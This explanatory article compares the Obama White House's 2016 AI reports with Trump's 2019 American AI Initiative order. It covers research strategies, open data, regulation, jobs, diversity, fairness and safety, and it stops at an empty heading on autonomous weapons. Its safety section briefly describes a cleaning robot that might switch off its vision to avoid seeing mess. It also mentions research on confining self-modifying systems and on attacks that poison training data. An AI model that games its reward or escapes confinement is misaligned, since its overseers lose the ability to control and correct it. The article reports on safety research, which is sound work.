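# From Obama's 2016 AI reports to Trump's 2019 American AI Initiative: what continued and what changed

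## What did the Obama White House publish on AI in 2016, and what did Trump order in 2019?

The American AI Initiative is a United States federal strategy on artificial intelligence (AI) that President Donald Trump launched on 11 February 2019 by signing Executive Order 13859. AI is a loose term for computer systems that do things people usually think require intelligence, such as recognizing images or translating between languages. In late 2016, during the last months of Barack Obama's presidency, the White House had published three documents on AI. Commentators have disagreed about how much of that work Trump adopted. Comparing the two takes some care because Obama's staff were writing advice, while Trump was giving instructions.

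The Obama White House published three documents on AI in 2016. On 12 October, the National Science and Technology Council released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016, "the policy report") and the council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016, "the research plan"). The Executive Office of the President released *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016, "the economy report") on 20 December. The Trump White House issued *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019, "the order").

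The same few offices were involved under both presidents. Congress established the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. Its director also manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which the White House uses to coordinate science policy across agencies. An older program under the NSTC, Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD), dates from a 1991 law. It coordinates its member agencies' computing research and reports what they spend. NITRD had 21 member agencies, according to its October 2016 newsletter. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees agencies' budgets and regulations, which gives it power over them that OSTP lacks.

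### How the 2016 documents came about

Ed Felten, then deputy U.S. chief technology officer at OSTP, announced the work on 3 May 2016. He promised four public workshops, a public report later in the year, and a new NSTC Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs derive rules from data, rather than following rules written by people as older systems did. In the announcement, which Robohub carried as *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016), Felten named jobs, safety and regulation among the hard questions, and said the new group would try to bring more AI into government services before the administration ended.

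The subcommittee had members from 20 departments and agencies, including the CIA and the Social Security Administration, and from seven White House offices. Felten co-chaired it with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards laboratory. Garris's 2017 slides, *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, give the dates of its charter as 6 May 2016 to 31 July 2017, which was about six months after the Obama administration ended.

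OSTP held five workshops between 24 May and 7 July, co-hosted with universities and research associations. They covered law and governance (Seattle), AI for social good (Washington), emerging topics (Palo Alto), safety and control (Pittsburgh), and social and economic effects (New York). More than 2,000 people attended in person. The research plan still lists four workshops, the number Felten had first announced.

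In June OSTP also asked the public for written comments. By the time the request closed on 22 July, OSTP had received 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profit groups and companies. Felten and Lyons (2016) announced the publication of these responses on 6 September. Terah Lyons was a policy adviser at OSTP and the subcommittee's executive secretary.

The subcommittee wrote the policy report between May and September. Its members surveyed the state of AI and the questions it raised for government, then made recommendations on subjects from open data to autonomous weapons. John Holdren, OSTP's director, and Megan Smith, the U.S. chief technology officer, signed the covering letter. GeekWire reported 24 recommendations, but the report's numbered list ends at 23. Most of the recommendations concern federal agencies, but a few are addressed to groups the White House had no power to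 instruct. In recommendation 12, the subcommittee asked industry to keep the government informed of its progress, and in recommendation 18 it asked schools and universities to teach ethics alongside computer science.

A separate NITRD task force wrote the research plan after the subcommittee requested one on 15 June. Its leaders were Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the spy agencies. The task force set priorities for federally funded research, especially in areas where companies were unlikely to invest, and grouped them into seven strategies. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research in 2015. The task force wrote that the plan did not define research agendas for individual agencies or set policy on the use of AI.

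The economy report grew out of Recommendation 15 of the policy report, which called for the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that serve the president directly, to study automation and jobs by the end of the year. Staff from five of those offices, including OSTP, OMB and the Council of Economic Advisers, completed the study eleven days early. They examined what AI might do to the labor market and proposed three broad strategies in response. By then Trump had won the election of 8 November, and the report described the problem as one for "the next Administration and its successors."

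### From January 2017 to the order

The officials who signed the 2016 documents left office with Obama. Garris's slides show the subcommittee at work in 2017, with Garris and Daniel Oates, a State Department officer, as the named co-chairs. The slides still list OSTP as a co-chairing office but don't name anyone from it as a co-chair.

Michael Kratsios, a deputy assistant to the president, came to speak for the new administration on technology. In August 2017, he and OMB director Mick Mulvaney sent agencies guidance on their research budgets that prioritized machine learning and autonomous systems. Trump named AI as a research priority in his February 2018 budget request. In a May 2018 fact sheet, the White House claimed that unclassified AI research spending had grown by more than 40 percent since 2015. That period includes the end of Obama's presidency, so the figure alone doesn't show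 how much of the growth came under Trump.

O'Brien (2018), in *Tech leaders push for more White House focus on AI*, reported for the Associated Press that Trump "hasn't said much, if anything," about AI, although his administration was warming to it. O'Brien was writing about a White House summit on 10 May 2018, where more than 100 officials, academics, heads of industrial laboratories and business leaders discussed research, the workforce, regulatory barriers and uses of AI in particular industries.

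Kratsios used the summit to announce a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence under the NSTC. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the National Science Foundation and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) would chair it. Its members were to be the government's most senior research officials. They would, among other tasks, advise the White House on research priorities and find ways to open federal data and computing power to researchers. According to OSTP's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018), the committee would also direct "the existing" subcommittee on machine learning and AI, so Obama's subcommittee had evidently survived the end date in its first charter.

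The new committee soon took up the research plan too. The government invited public comment on a revision in September 2018, and the National Science and Technology Council's *NSTC Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence November 2018 Update* (2018) describes the revision as under way. The updated plan, NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), appeared in June 2019, four months after the order, but the government had decided to revise the plan before the order was issued.

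### How an order differs from a report

White House reports are not binding, so agency heads could ignore any of the 23 recommendations they disliked. The officials who might have objected left office within months.

An executive order is a written directive from the president, mainly to executive branch officials. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a guide for Congress, that such an order can have the force of law if the president relies on a power that the Constitution grants or that Congress has delegated. Under a procedure President Kennedy set in 1962, OMB gathers comments on the draft from interested agencies, and the attorney general reviews its form and legality before the president signs. Few enforceable rules govern the process, and presidents have issued important orders without following it.

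Trump's order imposes duties only on agencies, not on companies or universities. Under section 10, it creates no right that a private party could enforce against the government, so a citizen who thought an agency had missed a deadline could not sue under the order.

The order also provides no money. It contains no spending figure, and agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations," meaning within the funds Congress has approved. This limits the comparison with 2016, because Trump could tell agencies how to rank AI among their funding priorities but could not increase the total by executive order.

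Executive orders remain in force after the president who signed them leaves office, until a later president revokes them or Congress or a court undoes them. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* recounts how George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Obama revoked it again in 2009.

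A survey can cover any question, whereas an order needs to include only what the president wants agencies to do under it, so an omission from the order does not necessarily mean the administration had dropped the topic. For example, the policy report discusses self-driving cars at length and recommends continuing to develop the rules for them, while the order does not mention them. Yet the Department of Transportation had already issued a new version of its 2016 policy on automated vehicles in September 2017, well before the order.

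### What the order requires

The order opens with five principles. The United States must:

- drive technological breakthroughs in AI;
- develop technical standards and reduce barriers to testing and deploying AI;
- train workers to develop and use it;
- foster public trust and protect civil liberties, privacy and "American values";
- promote an international environment that opens markets to American AI companies, while keeping critical technology from rivals and adversaries.

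The order then sets six objectives for the agencies that carry out the Initiative: sustain investment in research, widen access to federal data and computing resources, reduce barriers to the use of AI, ensure that technical standards guard against attack, train researchers and users, and implement a plan to protect the American advantage. These objectives match the principles fairly closely, except that public trust and civil liberties, which have their own principle, have no objective of their own. They appear instead as conditions on the objectives about barriers and standards.

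The Select Committee coordinates the initiative, and its co-chairs decide which agencies count as "implementing agencies." Sections 4 to 8 of the order assign the work. The deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days, counted from 11 February, fall on 12 May, 11 June and 10 August 2019.

| Section | Who must act | What they must do | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: research funding | Agencies that perform or fund AI research | Identify the programs that will give priority to AI and estimate spending on each | Each year, within 90 days of receiving appropriations |
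| 5: data and computing | OMB | Ask the public which federal data and models it wants opened or improved; investigate barriers to access | 12 May 2019 |
| 5 | OMB | Update its guidance on agencies' inventories of data and source code | 11 June 2019 |
| 5 | All agencies | Consider how to improve the data that AI researchers most want | 10 August 2019 |
| 5 | Select Committee, with the General Services Administration | Report to the president on cloud computing for federally funded research | 10 August 2019 |
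| 6: regulation and standards | OMB | Issue a memorandum to guide agencies' approach to AI, after publishing a draft for comment | 10 August 2019 |
| 6 | Implementing agencies with regulatory powers | Review those powers and send OMB plans for consistency with the memorandum | 180 days after the memorandum |
| 6 | NIST | Issue a plan for federal work on technical standards | 10 August 2019 |
| 7: workforce | Select Committee | Make recommendations on education and training | 12 May 2019 |
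| 8: protection | National security adviser | Give the president an action plan, which may be classified | 11 June 2019 |

Most of the order's deadlines are for producing documents, and OMB has more of them than any other agency. The duties that directly affect money and programs are worded more loosely. Under section 4, research agencies must "consider AI as an agency R&D priority, as appropriate" to their missions, starting with the fiscal year 2020 budget. They must set aside an amount they judge suitable for this priority and explain their plans to OMB and OSTP every year through NITRD. Under section 5, the heads of six departments and agencies, including Defense and Energy, must favor AI "to the extent appropriate" when they allot time on high-performance computers.

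Under Section 7, agencies that give educational grants are to consider AI a priority in existing fellowship and service programs, with preference for American citizens where the law allows. The section creates no new programs. Section 8 is based on a separate national security memorandum issued the same day as the order. Once the president approved the action plan, every agency that had received the memorandum would have to follow the plan in all its AI work.

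The subcommittee conceded in the policy report that practitioners had no single accepted definition of AI, and went through several. Section 9 of the order defines AI as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI," including research, prototypes, data sets and standards. This definition is circular and describes a budget category. It works well enough for section 4, where agencies have to count what they spend. It is of little help with section 6, which concerns the regulation of AI in private industry, because that technology may not have come from federal investment. An agency lawyer could not have learned from the order which products OMB's memorandum would cover.

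## Which parts of the 2016 approach continued?

The Trump administration kept more of the research plan than of anything else the Obama White House published on AI. Its June 2019 update kept all seven strategies, under the same headings and in the same order, and added an eighth on partnerships with companies and universities.

### How the 2019 update treated the 2016 text

In August 2018 the administration told the Select Committee to "refresh" the plan. In September NITRD asked the public whether the seven strategies needed revising or replacing, while the agencies that fund AI research made their own assessments. NITRD received nearly 50 responses from researchers, research organizations, professional societies, civil society groups and individuals. Kratsios wrote in the cover letter to the National Science and Technology Council's update that multiple respondents had reaffirmed the strategies,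 "with no calls to remove any" of them.

That is weaker evidence of approval than it sounds, because many of the respondents did research or spoke for people who did, and they had little reason to ask the government to fund less of it. The administration's own decision is better evidence, because it kept Obama's strategies after openly inviting proposals to replace them.

The 22-member writing team kept most of the 2016 text. They put a shaded box of new material at the top of each strategy and reprinted the 2016 section below it, with a warning that some details might be out of date. They cut the first edition's survey of AI's possible benefits, its short history of the field, its two closing recommendations and its worked examples, including one about a cancer-detection contest in which a pathologist working with an AI system made far fewer errors than either did alone.

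| Strategy | 2016 text, reprinted in 2019 | Added in the 2019 box |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make long-term investments in AI research | Fund risky work that may take decades to pay off, from robotics to general-purpose AI | Recent agency programs; the order's instruction to give AI priority in research budgets |
| 2. Develop effective methods for human-AI collaboration | Build systems that assist people, with better interfaces and language processing | The future of work |
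| 3. Understand and address the ethical, legal, and societal implications of AI | Design systems that are fair, transparent and consistent with law and social norms | "Trustworthy" AI; the order's principle on civil liberties and American values |
| 4. Ensure the safety and security of AI systems | Make systems reliable, testable and resistant to attack | Newly discovered ways to fool or corrupt machine learning systems |
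| 5. Develop shared public datasets and environments for AI training and testing | Share data, test facilities and open-source software | Computing power; biased data and leaks of private information |
| 6. Measure and evaluate AI technologies through standards and benchmarks | Write standards in ten areas, including safety and privacy; create more tests | Work in international standards bodies; the shortage of tests for trustworthiness |
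| 7. Better understand the national AI R&D workforce needs | Study the supply of AI researchers and the demand for them | Train more of them, starting in school |

The boxes for five of the seven strategies quote the order, so its research provisions fit easily under headings that Obama's task force had written. The team also twice called the 2016 work "prescient."

Some aims changed even though the headings stayed the same, most clearly in Strategy 7. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council wanted to better understand how many AI researchers the country needed, and it recommended that NITRD study the question before agencies took further steps. The heading still refers only to understanding workforce needs, but the 2019 summary is about improving "opportunities for R&D workforce development," and the box describes fellowships and training programs that agencies had already begun.

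Strategy 3 narrowed more in the executive summary than in the full text. The 2016 summary calls for both understanding AI's ethical, legal and social implications and designing systems that respect ethical, legal and social goals. The 2019 summary mentions only research on systems that address these concerns "through technical mechanisms." But the box below it calls for work with social scientists, lawyers and philosophers, and the reprinted 2016 text still covers both tasks.

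Strategy 5 expanded on its 2016 version, which is mainly about data, test facilities and software. The new box states that data are of little use without computers to process them, and quotes the order's provisions on high-performance and cloud computing.

The new Strategy 8 came partly from the public comments. Many respondents wanted the government to work more closely with companies, whose spending on AI research was rising fast. Strategy 8 describes four kinds of partnership: individual research projects, joint programs of open basic research, shared research facilities, and training. The 2016 task force had mostly been interested in research that companies would neglect, although it also asked whether there were opportunities to collaborate with industry. Some of the partnerships in Strategy 8 were older than the strategy itself. For example, the Defense Innovation Unit, through which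 the Pentagon buys commercial technology, dates from 2015, under Obama.

The writing team described the updated plan as "solely concerned" with research priorities, and it made no recommendations on regulation or on how people should use AI. Its continuity can therefore show only that Trump's officials accepted Obama's research agenda, not what they thought of the rest of the 2016 work.

### The plan after 2019

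The Biden administration kept the structure too. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* reaffirms all eight strategies and adds a ninth, on international collaboration in research. It also reuses text from both earlier editions. Under Strategy 1, six of the nine topic headings from 2016 reappear word for word.

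They also added the new president's priorities to the old strategies. Strategy 1 now called for investment in "fundamental and responsible" research, and the summary of Strategy 3 gained a reference to promoting equity. In its *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank in Washington, described a plan that Obama launched, Trump updated and Biden expanded, and that "has always reflected the priorities of the administration."

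The second Trump administration's request, which ITIF was answering, was quite different in tone from the one in 2018. On 29 April 2025, NITRD (2025) asked how "the previous administration's" plan "can be rewritten" to secure American leadership, whereas the 2018 request was about whether the strategies needed changing at all. According to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, the new plan would cover the next three to five years. NITRD posted 333 responses, about seven times as many as in 2018.

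The new plan seems to have been slow to appear. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised it in a passage on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. More than a year later, Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP still had to produce an AI plan that would settle the role of open-weight models in federal strategy. That was probably the same plan.

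Kratsios, who signed the covering letter in 2019, had become OSTP director by 2026, so any new edition would come from the office he now runs. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported in July that total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027, even as the government pledged the $5 billion for AI.

### Who carried the work over

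The plan changed little partly because some of the same people worked on both versions. Lynne Parker, who had led the 2016 task force with Jason Matheny, was OSTP's assistant director for AI by June 2019. She co-chaired the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, which was responsible for maintaining the plan, and was on the team that wrote the update. In January 2021 she became the first director of the National AI Initiative Office, which supports the Select Committee, and stayed in that post under Biden.

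Six of the update's 22 writers are named in the 2016 plan, and Parker was the most senior of them. The others include Michael Garris, a co-chair of Obama's subcommittee, and James Kurose of the National Science Foundation, who had signed the 2016 plan's covering letter and by 2019 co-chaired the subcommittee with Parker. Faisal D'Souza of NITRD's coordination office and David Kuehn of the Department of Transportation are named in all three editions. These people worked for agencies, so they didn't have to leave when Obama did.

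Part of the committee structure also continued. In 2016 the task force noted that NITRD had no working group on AI research and recommended that it consider forming one. By 2019 that group existed and had led the update. It reported to Obama's subcommittee, which carried out tasks for Trump's new Select Committee. The National Science and Technology Council presented this three-level structure as "a new framework to implement" the 2016 recommendation that agencies coordinate their research.

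### Research priorities and spending

Recommendation 13 of the policy report was that the government should prioritize basic and long-term AI research. Section 4 of the order is the nearest equivalent, but it doesn't favor basic research over applied, and the order's first objective emphasizes turning breakthroughs "rapidly" into useful capabilities. The preference for long-term work continued in the research plan, which quotes section 4 in the box for Strategy 1 to support a case for fundamental research.

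The published figures don't clearly show whether spending followed. The White House put unclassified spending at about $1.2 billion in 2016, up from $1.1 billion the year before. NITRD's first figures under the order, published in September 2019, showed a request of $973.5 million for AI research in fiscal year 2020.

These figures measure different things, so the lower 2019 figure does not necessarily mean that funding was cut. The 2019 figure leaves out the Department of Defense, one of the largest funders of AI research. The earlier figures covered unclassified research across the government, so they presumably included the department's unclassified projects. The 2019 figure was also a request to Congress, while the earlier ones were estimates of money spent.

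The categories may also differ. The task force gave its 2015 total for "AI-related technologies," which it did not define. The order's definition includes data sets, standards and computing infrastructure, some of which agencies might not have counted before. In 2018 the White House claimed that spending had grown by more than 40 percent since 2015. That would put unclassified spending above $1.5 billion, which is hard to reconcile with a cut, but the claim relies on the same undefined category. The order's clearest effect was to require agencies to count this spending every year.

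### Open data and standards

The order follows the policy report most closely on open data. In recommendation 2, the subcommittee asked agencies to prioritize releasing data that could train AI systems, and suggested an "Open Data for AI" initiative. Section 5 of the order made much of this compulsory. Every agency had to review its data and look for ways to give outside AI researchers more access.

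The purpose shifted slightly. The subcommittee had wanted to emphasize data that would help with social problems, but the order requires agencies to follow the research community's feedback. The order covers models as well as data.

Agencies could act on section 5 partly because of policies already set by Obama's OMB. Its 2013 memorandum M-13-13 directed agencies to manage their data as open by default and to keep an inventory of them, and a 2016 policy set similar rules for source code. The order directs OMB to improve these inventories for AI researchers. By 2019, two federal websites from the Obama years, data.gov and code.gov, together listed more than 246,000 items.

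The White House cited some of this earlier work in the order. It took its definition of open data from M-13-13 and from an OMB circular that Obama's officials had revised in 2016. It also told agencies to consult their senior privacy officials when choosing data to release, citing Executive Order 13719, which Obama had signed in February 2016 to create the Federal Privacy Council.

These citations are limited evidence of continuity, because lawyers drafting an order normally refer to whatever rules are in force, regardless of who made them. But Trump had canceled Obama directives he disagreed with, including several on climate change in March 2017, whereas the AI order revokes nothing. The order doesn't mention the three 2016 documents, and it couldn't have revoked them because they weren't binding.

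The 2016 task force wrote that government leadership was needed to drive AI standardization, and it listed ten areas in which AI needed standards. Section 6(d) of the order continued this effort by assigning NIST to plan the federal government's part in it. NIST submitted its plan on 9 August 2019, a day before the deadline.

The 2019 order's reasons for wanting standards were more competitive than those of 2016. The 2016 task force mainly wanted standards and tests so that researchers could compare systems and users could rely on them. The order also called for standards that support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems," but it required NIST to identify the standards bodies that federal agencies should seek to join, with the goal of putting Americans in leading technical roles.

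### Regulation

Neither administration wanted a broad new law or a new regulator for AI. Most of the 2016 public commenters who addressed the question advised against general regulation of AI research or practice, and the subcommittee took a similar view in the policy report. It said that when AI creates a risk in a product the government already regulates, such as a car or an aircraft, officials should first ask whether the existing rules cover that risk and, if they don't, consider adapting them.

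The subcommittee also advised that if a regulatory response to AI threatened to raise costs or delay useful products, regulators should look for ways to reduce the burden without harming safety or fair competition. The idea of lowering barriers therefore predates the Trump administration, although Trump's officials gave it much more weight. In 2016 it was a qualification to advice about managing risk, whereas in the order it appears in one of the five principles, forms one of the six objectives and accounts for half of what OMB's memorandum had to cover. Each time, the order attaches a condition, such as safe testing or the protection of civil liberties and privacy.

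The order left the details to that memorandum. OMB published a draft in January 2020 and issued the final version, M-21-06, on 17 November 2020, fifteen months late and two weeks after Trump lost the presidential election. The memorandum dealt with the order's circular definition by limiting its guidance to "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn to do specialized tasks. It applied to AI outside government, so it did not cover fairness in agencies' own use of AI.

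In M-21-06, OMB told agencies to avoid actions that would needlessly hold back AI innovation and growth. If an agency decided that existing rules were enough, or that a new rule's benefits would not justify its costs, it could do nothing or use milder methods such as guidance, pilot programs and voluntary standards. OMB also set out ten principles for agencies. Some, including flexibility and the weighing of costs and benefits, tend to restrain regulators, while others, including safety, transparency, public participation and non-discrimination, could support new rules.

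An official following the 2016 advice and one following M-21-06 might often have reached the same decision, since both would have looked at existing rules before writing new ones. But the 2016 official would have asked first whether the public had enough protection from a risk, while an official considering a new rule under M-21-06 had to assess early how it would affect innovation. OMB also warned against a precautionary approach that held AI to an impossibly high standard.

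The memorandum had little time to affect regulation under Trump. Agencies' plans for complying with it were not due until mid-May 2021, almost four months into Biden's presidency.

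## Which 2016 themes were dropped or weakened, and what was new?

The 2016 documents and the order differ most clearly on people whose jobs AI might take. Obama's economists wanted the government to retrain these workers, support them between jobs and increase their bargaining power over pay, while Trump's order deals only with training.

### Jobs and inequality

In its economy report, the Executive Office of the President cited two estimates of the share of American jobs that automation threatened over the next decade or two: 47 percent and 9 percent. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University arrived at 47 percent by asking AI experts which occupations machines could feasibly take over. Researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, objected that machines take over tasks, and that most occupations combine several.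 They counted only the jobs that machines could replace completely and arrived at 9 percent.

Neither figure is a forecast of unemployment. Obama's economists pointed out that about 6 percent of American jobs disappear every three months anyway, as businesses shrink or close, and that slightly more appear. They were more worried that AI might destroy jobs too quickly, or in occupations that people find hard to leave.

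The 2016 reports predicted that automation would hurt low-paid workers most. The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) sorted Frey and Osborne's results by wage and reported that 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 31 percent of jobs paying $20 to $40 and 4 percent of jobs paying more. The chart beside the text labels the same numbers as median probabilities of automation, a different measure, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The OECD study found a similar pattern by education, with 44 percent of American workers without a high school diploma doing highly automatable work, compared with 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree.

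The CEA also made its own estimate that self-driving vehicles could threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs. It multiplied the number of jobs in each of six driving occupations by a weight, meaning the share of those jobs at risk. For the 1,678,280 heavy-truck drivers, the CEA used a weight of 0.8 to 1.0, which gives a range from about 1,342,620 jobs to all of them. School-bus drivers got a weight of only 0.3 to 0.4, because someone would still have to look after the children.

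Heavy trucks account for more than half of the total at both ends of the range, so the estimate depends a lot on the weight the CEA assigned to them. It chose that weight after looking at job descriptions, case studies and surveys of the technology. The estimate leaves out any new jobs that self-driving vehicles might create, and the CEA warned that the changes could take decades.

In late 2026 it is still too early to judge these estimates. Frey and Osborne looked ahead roughly a decade or two from 2013, to about 2033, and the CEA set no date for its driving estimate.

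The economy report grouped its remedies into three strategies: invest in AI, educate and train Americans, and help workers through the transition. The order includes smaller-scale counterparts to the first two but nothing for the third, which covers the last four rows of the table below.

| Remedy | Economy report, December 2016 | The order, February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | More federal funding | Priority for AI within existing budgets |
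| Training | Up to six times the federal funding for job training, enough to retrain 2.5 million more people a year | Priority for AI within existing fellowship and service programs |
| Unemployment insurance | 26 weeks of benefits in every state, and up to 52 more where unemployment is high | Nothing |
| Wage insurance | Up to half of the lost wages of displaced workers who take a lower-paid job | Nothing |
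| Bargaining power | A higher minimum wage, wider overtime pay and stronger unions | Nothing |
| Tax | Higher taxes on large inheritances and on rich households' investment gains | Nothing |

The blank entries prove little by themselves. Most of these measures, including wage insurance and a higher estate tax, needed an act of Congress, so an executive order on AI could not have enacted them. Obama had already proposed several of them without success.

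Other decisions are better evidence that Trump rejected this part of the 2016 program. The tax law he signed in December 2017 roughly doubled the amount that heirs could receive free of estate tax, an amount Obama's economists had wanted to reduce. In September 2019 the Labor Department issued an overtime rule that covered far fewer workers than the Obama administration's rule, which a court had blocked.

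Trump had already addressed training outside the order, however, by setting up the National Council for the American Worker in July 2018 to develop a national workforce strategy. Under section 7 of the order, the Select Committee was to give the council technical advice on AI. The future of work also became a research topic. In the 2019 update, the National Science and Technology Council described a National Science Foundation program on how people and intelligent machines could work together, with wide participation in the workforce among its aims.

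### Mnuchin's remarks

Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had given the impression early on that the administration was not interested in the threat of AI to jobs. At an Axios event on 24 March 2017, he said that AI taking over human jobs was "not even on our radar screen" and was 50 to 100 years away, according to Axios' *Mnuchin* (2017). Larry Irving, a former Clinton administration official, called this view "actually kind of frightening," according to Engadget's *Treasury secretary doesn't see AI as a threat to jobs* (2017). Lawrence Summers, Clinton's former Treasury secretary, compared Mnuchin's view to denying climate change.

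Fortune (2017) defended Mnuchin, concluding from the video that by "artificial intelligence" he meant a general, human-like intelligence, which many experts thought was at least 50 years away. On that reading, he was close to the 2016 policy report, which also described such a system as decades off. But the job estimates in the economy report didn't depend on general intelligence, because a system that could only drive would be enough to replace a truck driver. So even on Fortune's reading, Mnuchin hadn't answered the economists' concern.

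Two months later, Mnuchin told the House Ways and Means Committee that he had misspoken, according to Business Insider's *Citing 'Star Wars,' Trump's treasury secretary revises claim about robots displacing humans*. Robitzski's *Someone Just Told Steven Mnuchin That Robots Are Real* called this a "sudden backpedal." Mnuchin had withdrawn the March remarks almost two years before the order, though they are often the first thing people remember about Trump's early AI policy.

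### Diversity and citizenship

Section 7 also changed whom the government most wanted to train. In the policy report, the National Science and Technology Council noted that women made up 18 percent of computer science graduates, down from 37 percent in 1984, and 13.7 percent of attendees at a leading AI conference in 2015. African Americans and Hispanics were also severely underrepresented in computing. The council thought this was bad for both the people left out and the technology, because a narrow group of developers might be more likely to build biased systems. Recommendation 14 called for a study of how to increase the "size, quality, and diversity" of the AI workforce.

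The order does not mention diversity. It directs agencies to give preference to American citizens, where the law allows, in training programs that prioritize AI, and calls for education proposals from the Select Committee that "focus on American citizens."

These aims don't directly conflict, since a program could favor citizens and still try to recruit more women. For some programs, the preference for citizens was also less of a change than it sounds. The National Science Foundation's main graduate fellowship, for example, was already closed to foreign students without permanent residence. Even so, the order was meant to keep the benefits of training in the country, and it gave agencies no instructions about which Americans were missing out on that training.

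Diversity remained a goal in the research plan. The 2019 update's new workforce text calls it "imperative" to broaden participation among underrepresented groups, and its new partnerships strategy includes the same goal. The update also reprints a 2016 passage that calls for studies of the AI workforce, including its diversity, and says that no official data on that workforce existed. This suggests that agencies had not yet filled the gap that recommendation 14 was meant to address.

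### Fairness in government decisions

The subcommittee made two recommendations about AI that helps officials make important decisions about individuals. Recommendation 16 asked federal agencies to take "extra care" that such systems worked and were fair, and to test them. Recommendation 17 asked agencies that help states and cities pay for these systems to review their grant terms, to ensure that the systems were transparent enough and backed by evidence of fairness. Speakers at the 2016 workshops had often cited software that some judges used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. ProPublica, a news organization, had published evidence that one such tool was biased against black defendants.

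Careful testing matters because a system can be unfair without anyone intending it. The National Science and Technology Council borrowed an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a website trains a program to detect false names. Invented names are often unique, so the program learns to flag any first name that appears only once in the data. But people from a small ethnic group with its own traditional names are also more likely to have such names, so the program will wrongly flag them more often than other people, even if the data represent the population accurately.

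The order contained no equivalent of either recommendation. It included civil liberties and privacy among its principles and required agencies to consider both when they opened up data. But it did not require agencies to check whether the AI systems they used to decide who got benefits were fair. The law firm Mayer Brown noted in *President Trump Launches AI Strategy for Federal Government* (2019) that the order also did not change how the government buys AI.

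The 2019 update kept fairness as a research priority, and the National Science Foundation was funding work on it jointly with Amazon. OMB's later memorandum on regulation listed non-discrimination as a principle, but only for AI outside government.

Trump returned to the government's own use of AI in Executive Order 13960, which he signed on 3 December 2020, seven weeks before he left office. The order set nine principles for federal agencies, including accuracy, transparency and respect for civil rights law. Agencies had to list their uses of AI, then fix or retire any that broke the principles.

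This restored much of recommendation 16 and went further in one way, because agencies had to act on the principles. But the 2020 order had no separate principle on fairness, and it exempted defense and national security systems. It also applied only to AI that federal agencies used, so it did not take up recommendation 17. A police department could still buy prediction software with federal money without meeting any new test under this order.

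### Safety and general AI

The Obama White House had taken a cautious interest in whether AI might one day outperform people at everything. The policy report distinguished narrow AI, which does particular tasks such as translation, from general AI, which would match a person across all mental tasks. It agreed with the prevailing view among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that fears of a superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability, "should have little impact on current policy."

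*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* argued that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not fears about general AI were justified, so it did not quite dismiss them. Officials would learn to handle speculative dangers by working on the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed, while paying for research on longer-term ones. The argument's weak point is its assumption that there would be time to learn this way, which depends on when general AI arrives. Even in 2016 experts disagreed about that, with estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away. Holdren and Smith wrote in their covering letter that general AI was very unlikely within 20 years, a forecast that in late 2026 still has about ten years to run.

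The subcommittee did want some warning if the forecast turned out to be wrong. In recommendations 10 to 12, it proposed to track AI milestones and report on them to senior officials, and it asked the government to monitor progress abroad and companies to share news of their own progress. Milestones that researchers had suggested included a robot that could do the full range of housework as well as a person, and a system that could apply what it had learned from one task to very different ones, such as going from translating English into Spanish to writing poetry in Russian.

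Recommendation 19 concerned safety engineering, the discipline that makes aircraft and power plants reliable. The subcommittee said AI developers still relied heavily on intuition and trial and error, and urged them to work with safety specialists on more rigorous methods. It took some of its examples from a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which describes a cleaning robot that might switch off its vision if its reward depends on seeing no mess.

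Trump's order does not mention general AI or superintelligence, and it assigns nobody to track milestones. Obama's subcommittee still existed and could have tracked them without being told to, but the order did not require it to report on the subject. In the order, safety mainly means reliability and protection against attack. The order calls for "safe testing," for standards that reduce systems' vulnerability to "malicious actors," and for a plan for standards that support trustworthy AI.

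The research plan kept far more. Strategy 4 of the 2019 update reprints the 2016 section on long-term safety, which considers software that might rewrite and improve itself. The National Science and Technology Council called for research on ways to:

- check that such a system still pursues its designers' original goals;
- confine a system while people evaluate it;
- enable a system to infer what its users value;
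- design values that a system could not alter when it modified itself.

The text added in 2019 is mostly about nearer-term problems. Attackers can make a system err by subtly altering its inputs, corrupt its training data so that it learns the wrong thing, or get it to reveal private information from those data. The 2019 update acknowledged that solutions "remain elusive" and listed new programs to defend against such attacks, including two that the intelligence agencies' research arm had announced in December 2018. It also repeated the advice to borrow from safety engineering, and called for methods of testing and containing AI that would keep up as systems became more powerful.

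Trump's officials therefore kept paying attention to AI safety as a research problem, including long-term safety. But they no longer called for senior officials to be warned regularly about how close the long-term risks were.

### Autonomous weapons

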